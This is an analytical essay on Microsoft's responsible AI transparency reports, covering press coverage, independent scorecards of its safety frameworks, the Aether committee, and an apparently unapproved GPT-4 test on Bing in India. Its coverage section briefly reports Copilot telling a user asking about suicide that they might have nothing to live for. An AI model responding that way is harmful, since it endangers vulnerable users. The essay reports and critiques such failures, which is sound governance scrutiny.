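Journalists who covered the 2024 report mostly repeated two of its figures. Microsoft had released 30 responsible AI tools for its customers, and its responsible AI staff had grown from 350 to over 400 in the second half of 2023. *Microsoft says it released 30 responsible AI tools in the past year* (Nguyen, 2024) gave both figures, and The Verge's *Microsoft says it did a lot for responsible AI* reported the same. McKay's *Microsoft Releases First Annual Responsible AI Transparency Report* added that 99% of employees had completed mandatory training. These figures are evidence that Microsoft was putting more effort into responsible AI, but they are little evidence of the results.

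Nguyen also listed failures from the same period. In March 2024, a user asked Copilot about ending their life, and it told them they might have nothing to live for. Microsoft said the user had tried to manipulate the chatbot, which the user denied. In October 2023, Bing's image generator had let people make pictures of cartoon characters flying planes into the Twin Towers. A few incidents can't show how often the products fail, but they are at least evidence about the products themselves.

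The most skeptical article was AI Business' *Microsoft Highlights Responsible AI Efforts in New Report*, which treated the report as Microsoft's latest attempt to look safety-focused after racing ahead in early 2023. It quoted Veera Siivonen of Saidot, an AI governance company, who said Microsoft owes transparency to the businesses that build on its work. She added that Microsoft in effect lends its trust to OpenAI by giving it access to Microsoft's customers. Windows Report's *Microsoft's first Responsible AI Transparency Report sheds light on the efforts* was friendlier and focused on the AI Red Team and the labeling of AI-generated images.

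*Microsoft Publishes First Responsible AI Transparency Report*, a legal note on JD Supra, is mostly about the Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft's promise to defend commercial customers who are sued for copyright infringement over the output of its AI products. Microsoft also pays any damages if the customer used the required filters and did not deliberately try to copy protected work. The note points out that Microsoft had not explained how it would judge a customer's intent, so the company could use the condition about intent to refuse help.

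Coverage in 2025 turned to regulation. TechRadar's *Microsoft says “Responsible AI” is now its biggest priority* and MSPoweruser's *Microsoft’s 2025 Responsible AI Report Shows Deeper Governance and Global Reach* discussed how Microsoft was preparing for the EU's AI Act. In *New Report Lifts the Lid on Microsoft’s Responsible AI Development*, Quinn highlighted the Sensitive Uses program and noted that 77% of its cases involved generative AI.

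Aether does not appear in the articles by Nguyen, AI Business, Windows Report, JD Supra, TechRadar or Quinn, so they offer no outside check on what Microsoft says about the committee. The omission isn't surprising, since a reporter writing a few hundred words is unlikely to mention a name from a list or a footnote.

### Scores from independent researchers

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested Microsoft's public claims more systematically in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which scored the sixteen companies that signed the commitments behind Microsoft's annual report. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on about three quarters of the scores. The whole team settled the rest.

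Microsoft scored 73.3%, meeting 22 of the 30 indicators. It ranked fourth, behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and above the average of 53%. The indicators it missed include sharing information with governments, red teaming for every kind of risk in the commitments, and a program to detect insider threats.

Microsoft also missed the indicator closest to Aether's work, on whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams. To pass, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. This looks a little strict, because Microsoft describes a review before release in which experts can add requirements, and Wang and colleagues admit that this indicator is hard to judge. But the one-sentence definition of Aether in the 2024 report would not have helped Microsoft pass, because it mentions neither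 resources nor authority.

The researchers collected transparency reports, among other documents, so Microsoft's 2024 report was eligible as evidence. The 2025 report came out too late to be eligible.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, were much harsher in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They graded twelve companies' policies on severe risks, including the first version of Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% and weighted the four groups of criteria equally.

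| Group of criteria | Microsoft | Median company | Best company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 32% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 13% | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 28% | 21% | 41% |
| Governing risks | 25% | 20% | 49% |
| Overall | 18% | 18% | 34% |

Microsoft and its peers all have low overall scores. The evaluators deliberately set a high standard, and think low scores may be natural in such a young field. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score only 54%.

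Microsoft tied for last place on identifying risks. Nearly all the companies did badly at looking for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, and most did not explain why they had left out some known risks. Microsoft's 2026 framework adds loss of control and harmful manipulation, which might raise its score on identifying risks. But Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft credit for promising to re-evaluate models at least every six months, and the 2026 framework has dropped that deadline for the deeper assessments.

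The governance scores are the most relevant to Aether. Microsoft scored highest of all the companies on internal audit (50%) and on making particular people responsible for risks (75%). The 75% seems generous, since the framework does not name the executives who make the final decision. Microsoft scored only 25% on having an executive risk officer, because the framework does not clearly define what the chief responsible AI officer does.

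OpenAI received 90% for its advisory committee, a Safety Advisory Group that reviews evidence on dangerous abilities and advises the company's leaders. Meta, Naver and Anthropic got partial credit for their own arrangements. Stelling and colleagues do not credit Microsoft, even though it has had a standing advisory committee for years, probably because its framework never mentions Aether. They graded only what was in each company's framework, so neither transparency report counted as evidence. They acknowledge that this method may underrate a company that does good work but documents little of it.

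The third assessment, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has no score for Microsoft. Researchers at Stanford and other universities run the index, which rates AI developers on 100 disclosures about their main model. Microsoft took part in the previous edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), with Phi-2. That edition based its scores on a separate report that each company prepared for the index. For the 2025 edition, the researchers contacted 23 companies, and Microsoft declined to take part. They used public information to score six other companies that had not submitted reports, but they did not do this for Microsoft.

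Companies were preparing their answers in May and June 2025, while Microsoft was finishing its own transparency report. Wan and colleagues list some of the excuses they heard, including that a team was too busy, but do not say which company gave which. Microsoft may have felt that an index built around a company's main model was a poor fit, since many of its products ran on OpenAI's models.

The 2025 edition asks developers how they organize the employees who build and release the model, and whether an internal or external body reviews the main issues before deployment. Microsoft did not answer these questions. An answer to the second could have shown whether Aether had any part in such a review. The average score fell from 58 to about 41 between the two editions, but the scores are not directly comparable because more than half the indicators were new.

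### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

All these scores measure what companies publish. A dispute over an early version of Bing provides rare evidence about whether Microsoft followed one of its review procedures.

The procedure belonged to the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft ran with OpenAI. In a document that AGORA dates to October 2023, Microsoft told the British government that the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021. It said they had agreed on levels of ability that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a product, and had used this process for several frontier models, including GPT-4. Microsoft published its first transparency report about six months after that document. Neither that 2024 report nor the 2025 report names the board in its main text.

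In June 2024 the *New York Times* published an account by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India, which some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. He said the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

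Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied Kokotajlo's claim, saying that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023. At that point the claim was fairly weak, because Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that it was his only specific complaint in the article and that Microsoft disputed it.

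Later accounts support Kokotajlo. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI, also describes the test as unapproved and adds that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell his board of directors about it. The *New Yorker* reported much the same in April 2026, after more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the magazine also found that OpenAI had advised against the test. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, later testified in Musk's lawsuit against the company that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the safety board evaluated it.

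Microsoft eventually changed its answer. Madhyamam reports that after the *New Yorker* article, the company confirmed it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. This account is secondhand, so the timing is less certain than the reversal. The confirmation, as Madhyamam describes it, covers the use of GPT-4, while the claim that Microsoft lacked approval comes from people at OpenAI, some of whom may have heard it from each other. Even so, sworn testimony and several consistent accounts make it very likely that the test went ahead without the board's review.

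The first denial may have been an honest mistake. Microsoft had told Semafor in February 2023 that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". If those tests were still running in 2022, Shaw could have confused the older models with the newer one. Microsoft may also not have considered a limited test a release, although it described the board's review as covering use in products as well as first releases.

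Campbell told the court that the model was not a huge risk. She said companies should get used to following their safety procedures before the technology becomes more powerful. This seems right, and it is why the case matters for the transparency reports. The 2024 report mostly covers 2023, so Microsoft had no particular reason to include a test from the year before. But a reader of the report's chapter on release decisions would not learn that the board existed, so they could not ask whether Microsoft always waited for the board's approval.

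The test in India may have overlapped with Aether's study of an early version of GPT-4. It is unclear whether Aether's experts knew about the test or whether anyone asked for their advice.

### Describing a process and showing that it works

Wang and colleagues argue that companies should disclose how they meet their public commitments, in a form that outsiders can verify. They suggest a report six months after the commitments that lists the actions taken for each one and makes clear whether the company changed its behavior. Writing about safety policies, Stelling and colleagues argue that without independent audits, outsiders cannot distinguish a company with good practices but little documentation from one that makes detailed promises and breaks them.

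Neither paper discusses Aether, but the same objection applies to what Microsoft writes about it. The two transparency reports give no dated case in which Aether advised a team, the team accepted or rejected the advice, and something happened as a result. Readers therefore can't tell whether Microsoft acts on the committee's advice or ignores it.

Microsoft has a reasonable answer. In *Providing further transparency on our responsible AI efforts*, the foreword to the 2024 report, Smith and Crampton list holding the company accountable as one of the report's purposes. The reports include case studies with specific requirements, and in one of them reviewers had a radiology feature turned off by default. They also give figures for reviews and red teaming that Microsoft had no legal duty to publish. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's assistant for office work, has outside certification under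 ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Microsoft has since started an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities, which could bring in more people from outside the company.

Annual publication helps too. Hutson and Crampton (2025) say in *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* that readers' feedback on the first report informed the second. Readers can also compare the reports to find changes, including ones that Microsoft does not point out. Without the earlier reports, nobody could have noticed that Aether was missing from the 2026 report.

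This answer is more convincing for the program as a whole than for Aether. Microsoft chose the case studies, and none of them mentions the committee. The figures count reviews but not refusals. Certification can show that a company has a sound system for managing AI, but it does not show the public what happened in a particular case.

Microsoft could also fairly reply that it has to protect its customers' confidential plans. But its training page on facial recognition explains what Aether's working group decided and why, without naming the police agency. Including a few cases like that in each annual report would largely answer the objection.
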